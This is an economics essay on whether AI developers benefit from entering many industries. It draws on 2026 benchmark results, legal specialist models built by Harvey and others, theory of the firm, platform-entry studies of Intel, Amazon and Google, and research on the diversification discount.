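The best general model also varies by industry. In *OccuBench* (2026), which uses language models to simulate workplaces, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest scores in education and science, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest in business and transport. The Chinese model Qwen 3.5 Plus did particularly well in commerce and healthcare, scoring 81 percent in each. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra in programming. A developer that enters many industries may therefore face a rival with a better general model in some of them.

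Still, the same few models lead in most fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 very difficult tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3 percent and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4 percent. Google's best model scored 10.9 percent and trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's in nearly every field. Kan and colleagues had to give partial credit in law and finance to tell the models apart more clearly.

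Tests at a single organisation also suggest that one general model can do much of the work in many fields, but that finishing the job often takes more than the model alone. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two scored 65 percent on average. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

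### Specialists built from general models

Application companies have started to supply some of what is missing by training models of their own. These are unlike BloombergGPT, because the companies usually begin with an open-weight general model and train it further on one kind of work. The main results are:

| Specialist | Quality | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5, from the coding-software company Cursor | Fully completed 20.4% of the *Agents' Last Exam* sample, the same as Opus 4.7 in Cursor's software | $87, against $2,012 for Opus 4.7 |
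| Applied Compute's legal model, built on GLM-5.1 | Met 91.3% of grading criteria, up from 85.3% before training | No comparison given |
| Harvey's Tenet, built on Kimi K3 | Completed almost twice as many legal tasks as Kimi K3 | About the same as before training |
| Harvey's document-review model, built on GLM-5.2 | Beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 on citations | About a tenth |
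| Harvey's model for searching a firm's past work, built on Qwen3.8-27B | Competitive with leading general models | 90% less per query |

Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) describes one of these projects. The company trained GLM-5.1 on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which has more than 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law, and held back some tasks for testing. The trained model met a larger share of the criteria than either GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. But it met every criterion on only 12.6 percent of tasks, up from 5.9 percent before training, and Opus 4.8 did so on more. This second measure matters because a lawyer may have little use for a memo that gets one important clause wrong.

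Much of the gain came from the model learning to produce the requested file every time, to stop rounding figures carelessly and to rely on the source documents. A later general model could learn these habits too, so they may not give a specialist a lasting advantage.

Tenet's results look similar. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* ranks Tenet second on the Legal Agent Benchmark and first on a related contracts test. Harvey designed both tests, but Tenet also substantially outperformed Kimi K3 on two legal tests from other companies. But on the hard part of a law and finance reasoning test, its score rose only from 36.0 to 36.8 percent, which wasn't statistically significant. Training seems to have improved its legal work more than its legal reasoning.

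Some improvements don't require training. *APEX-Agents* (2026) is a set of 480 tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Kimi K3's published score on the corporate law tasks was 58.8 percent. Without further training, it scored 67.5 percent with Harvey's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and files. The same harness raised Fable 5's score by 7.7 points but lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model before GPT-6 Astra, by 4.2 points. So work that adapts one model well may not carry over to its replacement.

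Training mattered more in merger reviews, where a task can involve up to 80 million tokens of documents. Harvey reports that no standard system met more than 43.8 percent of the criteria. GLM-5.2 reached 46.1 percent with software that let it delegate reading to other agents, and 60.1 percent after training with that software.

Overall, the evidence suggests that most of a model's ability comes from general training, even when the model is specialised. Further training for a narrow task can still produce a better or cheaper model, at least until the next general model comes out. A developer could make such specialised models from its own general model and still spread most of the training cost across them.

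### Why a cheap specialist can win

A specialised model can be cheaper because it is smaller, because it was trained to do the job with fewer tokens, or because its owner doesn't pay another company's markup. Harvey's search model cut the tokens used in completed searches by 58 percent because it no longer reread the same files for every question.

Whether to choose the cheaper model depends on the cost of mistakes. If p is the price of an attempt, w the chance that the result is good enough and L the cost of redoing a bad one, the expected cost of a task is

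p + (1 − w)L

plus the cost of checking the work, which is the same for both models. A specialist is worth using if it saves more on p than it adds through extra mistakes.

In GDPval, a professional's work cost an average of $361 per task, checking a model's work cost $86, and running GPT-5 cost roughly 76 cents. A specialised model at a tenth of GPT-5's price would save about 68 cents per task, but each percentage point of extra failures would add an average of $3.61 in professional time, so failing just 0.2 points more often would cancel the saving. Leading models in 2026 can cost more. Artificial Analysis puts Fable 5.1 at $7.63 per task on its main index, and a specialised model at a tenth of that price could fail 1.9 points more often before the saving disappeared. When professionals check and redo a model's work, quality still usually matters more than the model's price.

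For bulk work, a specialised model can be cheaper overall even if it makes more mistakes. Harvey's document-review tool can process 10,000 documents at a time. Suppose a customer asks 20 questions about each document, and each answer costs 10 cents with a general model and 1 cent with a specialised one. The customer would pay $20,000 for the general model or $2,000 for the specialised one. If each mistake costs $1 to fix, the specialised model would still be cheaper overall as long as its error rate was less than 9 percentage points higher. Kan and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

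Scarce computing power or energy can also make a smaller model the better choice. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, ran five open-weight general models on the GDPval tasks and had another AI model judge the results. GLM 5.2 produced the most net value, about $72 per task. The smaller Gemma 4 31B produced 56 percent as much with 23 percent of the energy. GLM 5.2 cost only about $2 per task to run, so a customer who could use either model would lose far more value than it saved by choosing Gemma. But a company with a fixed supply of energy and enough work to use it all would get about 2.5 times as much value from Gemma. Both models are general, but the same reasoning applies to small specialists.

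Price comparisons can exaggerate the advantage of specialised models, because they include the general model's markup. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Opus 4.7 cost 23 times as much as the specialist, Composer 2.5. But GPT-5.5, the best-value general alternative, completed slightly more tasks than either in the same software for about $180, which was about twice Composer's cost. Composer also took about 260 hours in total, against 78 for Opus 4.7. Its results came from tasks across many industries, so in practice it is a fairly general model.

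A company also has to recover the cost of training a specialised model. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* describes the switch to an in-house model as turning a variable cost into a fixed one. If a specialised model costs $2 million to train and saves $1 per task, the company recovers the training cost after two million tasks. Specialised models should therefore be most common in narrow work done in very large volumes. Companies may also want them to be less dependent on their suppliers.

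### How large is the adaptation cost?

The computing cost of adapting a model to an industry seems small next to the cost of building the model. Harvey trained Tenet on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, using roughly 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months. That is about 220,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.1 million at an assumed $5 per hour, or about a hundredth of the $100 million assumed for *a* in the basic example. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the experts who wrote and checked training material. Harvey calls human expert data a crucial part of the work, so the full cost could be many times higher.

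Developers may also have to adapt a model more than once per industry. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) describes adaptation as a substantial project for each workflow and each law firm. If adaptation costs an extra $1 million for each of 500 customers, the adaptation cost per industry, a, rises from $0.1 billion to $0.6 billion. If a rises by the same amount in all ten industries and the other costs in the basic example stay the same, SC falls from 4.3 to about 3.5. Each industry would need thousands of such projects for a to approach $5 billion, where SC was 1.3.

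So the adaptation cost a is probably low enough for one general model to serve many industries, particularly where the work is digital and easy to check. It is likely to be highest where the necessary knowledge is private or unwritten, or where testing is slow. But low adaptation costs also help application companies. Harvey started from a model that anyone can download, so it paid for adaptation but not for the general model.

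## Selling the model or entering the industry

If one model works in ten industries, it makes sense to use it in all ten, but one company doesn't have to own all ten businesses. David Teece made this point about diversified firms in articles from 1980 and 1982. *Capabilities and Coherence in Firms and Markets* (Langlois 1993) summarises his argument that, even with economies of scope, production costs alone don't determine which activities belong under one owner, because the owner of a shared input can often sell or rent it. *Towards an Economic Theory of the Multiproduct Firm* (Teece 2003, a reprint of the 1982 article) attributes diversification to the high cost of trading the services of specialised assets, which leads firms to enter a second industry when that is cheaper than finding someone to rent to.

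In the ten-industry example, entering one industry costs a developer $1.1 billion, most of it for complementary assets, while a newcomer that trains its own model spends $11.1 billion. If the newcomer instead rents the developer's model for $0.2 billion more than the model costs to run, it spends $1.3 billion, and the developer's advantage falls from $10 billion to $0.2 billion. If the newcomer also already owns $0.3 billion of the necessary licences and data, it spends $1 billion, less than the developer.

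Even the $0.2 billion is less of an advantage than it seems, because a developer that replaces its customer loses the API margin. If the industry's product brings in $1.5 billion and the developer rents out its model, the developer and the application company each earn $0.2 billion. Entering and taking over all the sales would earn the developer $0.4 billion. The increase equals the application company's profit, so the developer would gain very little by entering an industry where competition has already reduced that profit to almost nothing.

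The API margin also has to pay for training. At $0.2 billion per industry, a developer needs customers in 50 industries to recover $10 billion. With only ten, it would need a margin of $1 billion in each, which would also be its cost advantage there over a company that rents the model. A developer with many customers can recover the cost of training with a small margin, which leaves it with little cost advantage over them. Competition from other developers and from open-weight models also limits how much it can charge.

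### What an API contract can cover

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms exist because using markets is costly, and that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from someone else. Langlois illustrates the cost of using markets with the example of a secretary. Agreeing a price for every letter and phone call would be a nuisance, so an employer pays a salary and decides the tasks as they come up.

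*Diversified firms* (Wernerfelt, 2021) builds a theory of diversification on the same idea. One contract that covers 100 uses of an input costs less than 100 separate contracts, so owning the input can be cheaper than renting it in small pieces. For example, a brand name could sell many more products than it does, but a contract that lets two firms share it is hard to write, so the owner usually launches the other products itself. *The Existence and Nature of Multi-business Firms*, also by Wernerfelt, examines a sample of acquisitions and finds that the acquired businesses came to use a mix of inputs closer to that of their new owners. This fits the theory, although a new owner might impose its own methods for other reasons.

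By this reasoning, a general model is a poor basis for diversification because it is so easy to rent out. One standard contract covers almost any request, and a customer can buy a few cents' worth. The developer's engineers are a better basis. A team that understands both the model and insurance claims is hard to rent out by the hour, and one insurance product may not keep it busy. Similarly, Wernerfelt describes how a company with one luxury brand might need a second before it could employ its own specialists in digital advertising for luxury goods. But an insurance team would give the developer a reason to expand into other kinds of insurance, and probably not into drug discovery.

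An API contract works less well when the customer wants something nonstandard. A bank might ask the developer to include loan files in its next training run, reserve computing power for busy days, or accept liability for mistakes. Each request needs negotiation, and neither side can foresee everything that might go wrong. Langlois argues that such difficulties are mostly short-run, because they come from change and uncertainty and shrink as work becomes routine. AI models are changing quickly, so the case for putting the model and the product in one company may be stronger now than it will be later.

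Firms are also at a disadvantage when they do unfamiliar work. Langlois describes an argument by the economist G. B. Richardson that firms tend to stick to activities that need similar abilities. A company that makes ink could probably make clothing dye, but it wouldn't be especially good at publishing books, even though books need ink. Training a model for lawyers takes similar abilities to training one for doctors, but practising law and practising medicine take different ones. Richardson expected firms to combine activities that need different abilities mainly through what people would now call strategic alliances.

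### Hold-up and who should own the product

Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's approach, emphasised the danger of hold-up. If a company invests in something that works with only one supplier, that supplier can later demand more money. The company may foresee this and invest less.

An application company might spend $100 million adapting a developer's model to insurance claims, and switching to another model would waste $60 million of that. The developer could then raise its charges by almost $60 million before the company had reason to leave. Harvey's tests of its software suggest that some adaptation is specific to one model. But if the company also had $1 billion of licences, data and sales staff, these would be just as useful with another model, so the developer couldn't use them to raise its charges further.

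Hold-up is a reason for one company to control both the model and the product, but that company needn't be the developer. The application company is more at risk, because the developer can use the same chips to serve other customers. The application company can protect itself by using several suppliers or by training an open-weight model, as Harvey did. So hold-up probably better explains why application companies want their own models than why developers would want to enter insurance.

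Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1990), studied how ownership affects investments that no contract can fully specify. An asset's owner decides what happens to it in situations the contract doesn't cover, so the owner can bargain for a larger share of any gains and has more reason to invest. Hart and Holmstrom (2002) describe this literature as explaining the boundaries of firms through incomplete contracts and property rights.

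For example, a group of insurance specialists could put $40 million of time and money into learning how to handle unusual claims, which would add $60 million to the value of an AI claims product:

- If the developer owns the product, the specialists can't use it elsewhere. Splitting the $60 million equally would give them $30 million, so they don't make the effort.
- If the specialists own the product, they could move it to another developer's model and still get $40 million of the extra value. They only have to split the other $20 million, so they end up with $50 million and the effort is worthwhile.

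Developer ownership would therefore reduce net value by $20 million. But the same reasoning can favour developer ownership when the most important investment is training the next model to handle claims, because a developer that expects to lose half the gains to an independent insurance company may not make that investment. Ownership should go to whoever makes the investment that matters most and is hardest to write into a contract. That plausibly favours specialists where progress depends on knowledge of particular clients, and developers where it depends mostly on better training.

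The specialists' outside option also depends on whether other models could run their product. If none could, owning the product would give them only $30 million, the same as they would get as employees. Competition between developers therefore makes it easier to leave adaptation to independent companies.

### The risk of copying

A developer might enter an industry because it fears renting out its model. Teece (2015) notes in *Intangible Assets and a Theory of Heterogeneous Firms* that knowledge is non-rival but often hard to trade, because property rights over it are narrow and it loses value when competitors use it. He adds that companies can keep a technology secret more easily if they can sell the product without revealing how the technology works.

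An API lets a developer sell the use of its model while protecting the know-how behind it fairly well. The model's weights stay on computers the developer controls, and customers see only the answers. Customers can also try the model before they commit to it, whereas a seller of ordinary know-how often can't demonstrate it without giving it away. But a customer can use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Application companies can also learn which tasks AI does well and then move to a cheaper supplier.

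The risk that customers will use a model's answers to copy it is a reason to restrict access, but a weak reason to enter one industry while renting the model to others. If law firms and hospitals can already use the model, refusing to rent it to banks does little to stop a determined copier. Selling a finished legal product doesn't prevent copying either, since its customers also see the model's answers. The developer would have to keep the model for its own private use. That might work in quantitative trading, where outsiders see the trades but not the reasoning behind them. In most industries, the developer would give up a lot of API revenue for this secrecy.

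### Two profit margins or one

Renting the model can also reduce the combined profit of the developer and the application company when each adds a margin. Suppose demand for an AI legal product is P = 10 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold, and each unit costs 1 to produce. A developer that sells the product itself earns a profit of (10 − Q − 1)Q. Its maximum profit is 20.25, which it earns by selling 4.5 units at a price of 5.5.

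If the developer instead rents the model for w per unit to one application company with no competitors, that company sells (10 − w)/2 units. The developer earns (w − 1)(10 − w)/2, which is highest when w is 5.5. The application company then sells 2.25 units at 7.75 each. The developer makes about 10.1 and the application company about 5.1, for a total of roughly 15.2. Customers pay 41 percent more than they would with an integrated firm and buy half as much. Combining the two businesses would raise total profit by a third and also benefit customers.

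But the gain depends on how many application companies there are. The table assumes that they are all the same and that each decides how much to sell while taking the others' sales as given:

| Who sells the product | Price to customers | Developer's profit | Application companies' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application company | 7.75 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Two application companies | 7.00 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
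| Five application companies | 6.25 | 16.9 | 2.8 |
| Many competing application companies | 5.50 | 20.25 | 0 |
| The developer alone | 5.50 | 20.25 | – |

With many competing buyers, the developer already earns 20.25 by charging 5.5 for the model, so entry adds nothing. Economists call this the single-monopoly-profit result. A company that controls one essential input can collect the full monopoly profit through the price of that input, and can't collect it again by taking over the next stage. (There are exceptions, such as entry that protects the developer's position in the market for models.)

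The developer therefore has cheaper options than entering the industry. Attracting a second application company would raise its profit from 10.1 to 13.5 without buying any complementary assets. It could also rent out the model at its cost of 1 per unit and add a fixed annual fee. A single application company would then sell 4.5 units at a price of 5.5, and the developer could charge it a fee of up to 20.25. Discounts for customers that commit to large purchases move prices partway toward this arrangement.

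Głowicka and Málek's *Digital Empires Reinforced?* described the market for AI applications in early 2024 as very competitive because it was easy to enter. Where that is still true, double margins are a small problem. They should matter more where a few companies control something scarce, such as hospital records. Teece similarly advises firms to own the complements they can't get from competitively priced suppliers. But the developer may also struggle to obtain a scarce complement.

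All this assumes the developer has no close rivals. If competition between developers pushes the price of the model down to 1, a lone application company makes 20.25 and the developer makes nothing. The developer would then be tempted to enter the industry. If it competed on equal terms, each company would earn 9, before the cost of complementary assets. Entering could be a good investment, but any newcomer that can rent a model at 1 could do the same, so the profit wouldn't come from economies of scope.

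### Better adaptation, but only one model

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, analyse what happens when a developer and an application company become one firm. They consider two periods. In the first, the application company rents a model from an established developer and decides how much effort to put into adapting it. The more people use the product, the more the company learns about that model, and the cheaper further adaptation becomes. In the second, a rival developer offers another model. The company can switch, but it would then lose the benefit of what it learned about the first.

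The established developer also decides how much technical information and how many tools to publish. Publishing more makes its model easier to adapt, but some of what it publishes will also help customers adapt the rival's model. Xu and colleagues find that its best strategy depends on how much the application company learns:

- If learning is weak, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave.
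- If learning is stronger, it keeps the fee high but publishes less, which makes the rival's model harder to adopt.
- If learning is stronger still, it lowers the fee to encourage use and publishes more than before, because the customer's experience is now enough to keep it from leaving.

Integration removes the fee, so the application business keeps all its revenue from each use and has more reason to invest in adaptation. But in the main version of the analysis, it must use its owner's model in both periods. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, each unit of use brings in revenue of 5, and the high fee is half that. The formulas imply that integration doubles first-period adaptation effort, from about 3.1 to 6.3. If the company learns nothing from experience, integration reduces second-period effort from 14.1 to 6.3, because the company can't switch to a rival model that has become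 much easier to adapt.

The same formulas give these totals over both periods. Joint profit is that of the established developer and the application company, and leaves out the rival:

| Strength of learning | Joint profit, separate firms | Joint profit, one firm | Benefit to users, separate firms | Benefit to users, one firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 103.8 | 39.1 |
| 0.15 | 43.4 | 45.9 | 103.8 | 92.9 |
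| 0.18 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 103.8 | 107.7 |

So integration is worthwhile when experience with one model is very valuable and doesn't transfer to others. In the middle row, integration is good for the two companies but bad for users. Xu and colleagues also consider an integrated firm that can use the rival's model for some of its work. This reduces any loss from integration, although a developer may not like paying to use a competitor's model in its own legal product.

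The analysis assumes that the two models are equally capable before adaptation. In practice the best model varies by industry and can change within months, so being tied to one could cost more than estimated here. Xu and colleagues give Cursor as an example of an application company that combines models from several developers, which a developer would find awkward to imitate in its own product. But a developer with a clear lead in an industry would lose little by using only its own model there.

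A company in another line of business can also buy a model developer, as Databricks, which sells software for managing company data, did with MosaicML in 2023. Other arrangements fall between renting a model and full integration. Xu and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission study which found that AI partnerships, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, differed in equity, revenue sharing, control and exclusivity. A developer that expects its model to make an insurer much more profitable could buy shares in the insurer without learning how to run it.

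### How Intel, Amazon and Google chose

Suppliers of earlier general inputs faced similar choices. Conti, Gambardella and Novelli argue that firms with general resources have more reason to supply other firms, and their argument is easy to apply to AI developers. A developer with no insurance business loses nothing when its model makes an insurer more competitive. If it owns an insurer, every other insurer that rents the model is a competitor, and the developer has to weigh API revenue against its own insurance sales.

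*Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) found that Intel didn't believe it had the capabilities to enter every possible market, so it needed other companies to make products that worked with its processors. Those companies had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze their profits once they had invested. Intel used its organisational structure and internal processes to make its promises of restraint more credible.

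AI developers could have the same problem. An application company might consider investing $1.1 billion in an industry to earn an expected $0.2 billion a year for ten years. If it thinks the developer will take over its market after five years, it expects to earn only $1 billion and won't invest. The developer then loses the API revenue, unless it can find another customer or do the work itself.

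Amazon was less restrained about competing with the outside sellers on its online marketplace. In *Competing with Complementors*, Zhu and Liu (2018) tracked 163,853 electronics, toys, sports goods and household items that only outside sellers offered on Amazon in June 2013. By April 2014, Amazon had started selling 4,852 of them, or 3 percent. It was more likely to choose products with high prices, strong sales, good reviews and low shipping costs. The odds that Amazon would start selling a product were 25 percent higher if its average rating was above 4 than if it had no rating.

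Amazon tended to avoid products that needed more work from sellers. Zhu and Liu measured that work by how often sellers answered customers' questions, and each additional answer per month reduced the odds of entry by about 10 percent. They suggest that a difference in investment may explain why Amazon and Intel behaved differently. Companies that build products around Intel's chips often have to make large investments first, while sellers on Amazon usually risk much less, so Intel has more to lose by frightening companies off.

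To estimate the effects of entry, Zhu and Liu compared the products Amazon had entered with similar products it hadn't. The products Amazon had entered were priced about the same, but their shipping cost $1.84 less on average and they ranked much higher in sales. Outside sellers were 6 percentage points more likely to have stopped offering them. Affected sellers also reduced the total number of products they offered by 24 percent relative to other sellers. The study wasn't an experiment, and Amazon may have known things about demand that the data didn't include.

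Amazon entered 3 percent of the products in ten months, and at that rate it would have entered about 30 percent within ten years. Adding a product was cheap for Amazon because it already had warehouses, customers and a delivery network. So Amazon's behaviour is probably a better guide to whether a developer will copy a popular writing tool than to whether it will open a bank.

Amazon's commissions help explain why it started selling products that its sellers already offered. It charged sellers a percentage of each sale, from 6 percent for computers to 45 percent for Kindle accessories, and gave up that income when it replaced a seller. It could have raised commissions instead, but they applied to whole categories, whereas selling products itself let it choose the most profitable ones. Similarly, a developer that charges everyone the same price per token can't easily charge more for the uses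 where its model is worth most, so it may prefer to sell its own products for those uses.

Entry doesn't always discourage other companies. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* followed 6,620 apps on Google's Android around the time Google introduced its own photo app in 2015, and associated Google's entry with a substantial increase in innovation by other developers. *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* found that Android developers responded to the threat of entry by changing their products and how they made money from them. Google may have pushed some of them into less profitable areas, but it may also have reduced duplicated work. One possible reason for the difference from Amazon is that a photo app can add features that Google's lacks, whereas a shop selling the same toy as Amazon has few ways to stand out.

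Developers' choices during a boom may not show which arrangement is cheaper in the long run. Langlois cites the economist John Jewkes, who suggested in 1930 that firms may take on more stages of production in periods of rapid growth because strong demand allows inefficient structures to survive. A company growing as fast as Anthropic could, for a while, run several businesses that specialists would run better.

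## How diversified firms have been valued

If diversified firms had large economies of scope, investors would normally pay more for them than for a comparable set of specialized firms. Economists have tested this with stock prices since the early 1990s. The first studies found that diversified firms were worth about 15 percent less, a gap known as the diversification discount. Later studies attributed much or all of the discount to poor comparisons, and some found a premium.

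### How economists measure the discount

The divisions of a diversified firm have no share prices of their own, so economists estimate what each would be worth alone. They find the median ratio of market value to sales among single-industry firms in the division's industry, and multiply it by the division's sales. Adding up the divisions gives the firm's imputed value. Excess value compares this with the firm's actual value, which is the value of its shares plus its debt:

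excess value = ln(actual value / imputed value)

A negative excess value means a discount. Suppose a firm has sales of 100 in an industry where the ratio is 1.5, and sales of 200 in an industry where it is 0.8. Its imputed value is 150 + 160 = 310. If its actual value is 270, its excess value is ln(270/310), or about −0.14, which is a discount of 13 percent. For small discounts the logarithm and the percentage are nearly the same, and economists often use them interchangeably.

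Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value*, applied this method to US firms from 1986 to 1991 and also tried ratios of value to assets and to earnings. On average, diversified firms were worth 13 to 15 percent less than their imputed value. For each division, Berger and Ofek used the narrowest industry category with at least five single-industry firms, and they left out any company with a financial business.

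Lang and Stulz (1994), in *Tobin's q, Corporate Diversification, and Firm Performance*, had already found a discount with a slightly different measure. Tobin's q is a firm's market value divided by what it would cost to replace its assets, although economists usually have to use the assets' value in the firm's accounts instead. In yearly comparisons from 1978 to 1990, firms with two lines of business had a lower q than comparable single-industry firms. Differences in size, access to finance and research spending didn't explain the gap. Lang and Stulz also found no evidence that diversification gave firms a valuable intangible asset.

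A third, fourth or fifth line of business made little further difference to q. If the difficulty of managing many businesses caused the discount, one might expect the discount to grow with each additional business. This pattern hints that the discount had more to do with the kind of firm that diversifies.

Investors also seemed to approve when firms became less diversified. Maksimovic and Phillips (2006), in *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*, describe a study by Comment and Jarrell covering 1978 to 1989, in which firms had unusually high stock returns in the year they narrowed their focus. The study also found that diversified firms didn't make more use than other firms of two supposed benefits of diversification, the ability to carry more debt and less need to raise money from outside investors.

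Graham, Lemmon and Wolf (1998) note in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?* that, by the standard method, firms with discounts had lost over $800 billion of value by 1995. If the discounts were real, the owners of these firms could have made a great deal of money by breaking them up.

### Do weaker firms diversify?

Firms that choose to diversify may differ from those that don't. A company whose main market is shrinking has more reason to look for a new one, and investors may already put a low value on it. It would then trade at a discount after diversifying even if diversification did it no harm.

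Campa and Kedia (2002), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, tried three ways to remove this effect from US data for 1978 to 1996. The first looked at changes within each firm, to exclude lasting differences between firms. The second used factors that plausibly influence the decision to diversify but don't directly affect a firm's value. The third was a standard correction for unobserved differences between firms that diversify and firms that don't. The discount shrank with all three, and sometimes it became a premium. Maksimovic and Phillips also describe a study in which Belén Villalonga compared 167 cases of single-industry firms diversifying with 40,757 yearly observations of firms that hadn't. She found that diversification had no effect on value after allowing for how likely each firm was to diversify.

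These corrections depend on statistical assumptions that are hard to check, and 167 cases is a small sample. Hund, Monk and Tice, in *The Berger-Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, repeated Villalonga's matching exercise with a much larger sample and found that the discount barely changed. Lang and Stulz had also found only weak evidence that firms had a lower q than their industry average before they diversified. So self-selection may explain part of the discount, but how much is uncertain.

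Graham and colleagues have more direct evidence about the businesses that diversified firms buy. They studied 286 acquisitions between 1980 and 1995 in which both companies were already publicly traded. The buyers' excess value fell by about 6 percent over the two years around the purchase, mostly because the targets were already worth about 9 percent less than typical firms in their industries.

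Graham and colleagues illustrate the effect with a buyer that pays a fair price for a weak company:

| | Sales | Market value | Imputed value | Excess value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 100 | 115 | 115 | 0 |
| Target | 65 | 70 | 81 | −15% |
| Combined firm | 165 | 185 | 196 | −6% |

The combined firm is worth exactly as much as the two separate companies were, but by the standard measure diversification has reduced its value by 6 percent.

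Most of the 286 acquisitions didn't increase the number of business lines that the buyer reported, so Graham and colleagues also studied single-industry firms that did add a line. The average excess value of these firms fell from about zero to −13 percent, close to Berger and Ofek's estimate. About half of the fall occurred because the firms they bought were already discounted. The remaining discount of 6 or 7 percent could be a real cost of diversification. Firms that added business lines through internal growth, or only by changing how they reported their results, had no discount. These firms may be the more relevant comparison for a developer that builds a legal or medical product itself instead of buying a company.

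In *Dissecting Conglomerates*, Boguth, Duchin and Simutin (2016) found that the core divisions of diversified firms were worth 23 percent less than comparable independent firms, and peripheral divisions only 11 percent less. They inferred the value of divisions by comparing diversified firms with each other. For example, if a firm with sales of 100 in software and 100 in steel is worth 250, and a firm with sales of 200 in software and 100 in steel is worth 400, then 100 of software sales is worth 150 inside a diversified firm. If diversified firms were worth less mainly because they had entered the wrong industries, the peripheral divisions, which are newer and smaller, should have the larger discount. The larger discount on core divisions fits the idea that firms diversify when their main business is doing badly, although a neglected core business would produce the same result.

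Not everyone accepts that selection explains the discount. In *Does diversification destroy value?* (2002), Lamont and Polk looked at changes in diversity that firms didn't choose. For example, if a firm makes both steel and software, and investment surges across the software industry but not in steel, the firm's two industries become more different even though the firm has done nothing. Among 1,987 diversified firms between 1980 and 1997, about 80 percent of the changes in this kind of diversity came from events in the industries. When diversity rose for this reason, excess value fell.

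Villalonga replied that this measures how different a firm's industries are, not how many it is in, and that the two are barely correlated. That is a fair objection to using the result to explain the average discount. But a measure of how different the industries are makes the result more relevant to AI developers, because law, banking and drug discovery need very different amounts of investment at different times.

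### Problems with the comparison

The studies by Berger and Ofek, Lang and Stulz, and Campa and Kedia relied on the business segments that companies report to investors. At the time, companies had to report a segment separately only if the segment made up at least 10 percent of sales, assets or profits, and they could combine related activities into one segment. *Diversification Discount or Premium?* (Villalonga, 2004) instead used US census records that list the industry of every plant, shop and office.

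Using census records instead of the segments that firms report reversed the result. Villalonga applied both sources to the same 12,708 yearly observations of firms from 1989 to 1996. The average firm reported 1.7 segments but was in 7.9 industries according to the census, and one firm was in 133. After adjusting for industry, the q of diversified firms was 0.18 lower than that of single-industry firms with the reported segments, but 0.28 higher with the census records. (The average q in the sample was 1.8.) Many of the firms usually classed as single-industry were diversified according to the census.

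Villalonga offers two explanations. First, reported segments already combine related activities, so the usual studies may have measured only unrelated diversification, which could have a discount even if related diversification has a premium. Second, companies may group their activities to hide the profitable ones from competitors, which makes their segments look worse than they are. Among companies that reported one segment but operated in several industries, 81 percent had that segment classified under an industry that wasn't their largest.

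Villalonga's case against the old data is easier to accept than the size of the premium she found. Using a logarithmic measure like Berger and Ofek's and controlling for size, profits and investment, she found a premium of 0.38, or about 46 percent. Taken literally, that premium implies that breaking up the average diversified firm would destroy nearly a third of its value. Her census data included few true single-industry firms, and they were small, with average assets of $119 million against $2.3 billion for the diversified firms. Maksimovic and Phillips suggest that the premium may come from comparing large firms with small, unproductive ones. Among firms that operated only in manufacturing, the premium was close to zero.

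Accounting rules can also create a discount. *Conglomerate Firms, Internal Capital Markets, and the Theory of the Firm* (Maksimovic and Phillips, 2013) describes research by Cláudia Custódio on companies that buy other companies for cash. The buyer records the target's assets at the price it paid, which is usually higher than their value in the target's own accounts.

For example, a company worth 200 with assets of 100 has a q of 2. It borrows 100 to buy a company worth 100 with assets of 50, which also has a q of 2. The combined firm is worth 300, but its accounts show assets of 200, so its q is 1.5 even though neither business has changed in value. Diversified firms make a lot of acquisitions, and Custódio found that this effect explains a large part of their discount. But it can't explain all the published estimates, because a discount also appears when economists compare value with sales,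 which don't depend on how a company records its assets.

Hund and colleagues found a simpler problem that also affects comparisons based on sales. Investors pay less per dollar of sales for large, old firms than for small, young ones, probably because young firms have more room to grow. Diversified firms are mostly large and old. In the usual method, they were about 15 times as large and 3.5 times as old as the firms economists compared them with.

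Suppose a diversified firm has sales of $400 million, split equally between two industries. Firms of about that size are typically worth 1.60 times their sales, while firms with sales of $200 million are typically worth 1.78 times theirs. Comparing the diversified firm with two firms half its size gives a discount of 10.7 percent, even if it is worth the same as other firms of its size.

Hund and colleagues used 102,497 yearly observations from 1977 to 2016, nearly seven times as many as Berger and Ofek had. They got very different results depending on the comparison:

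| What they compared | Average result |
|---|---|
| Diversified firms with single-industry firms in the same industries | 11% discount |
| The same, after shifting the industry codes so that they no longer matched | 11% discount |
| Large single-industry firms with groups of smaller firms, as if they were diversified | 10.6% discount |
| Diversified firms with single-industry firms of similar sales and age | 7% premium |
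| A mix of the first and last, weighted by how closely share prices moved together | About zero |

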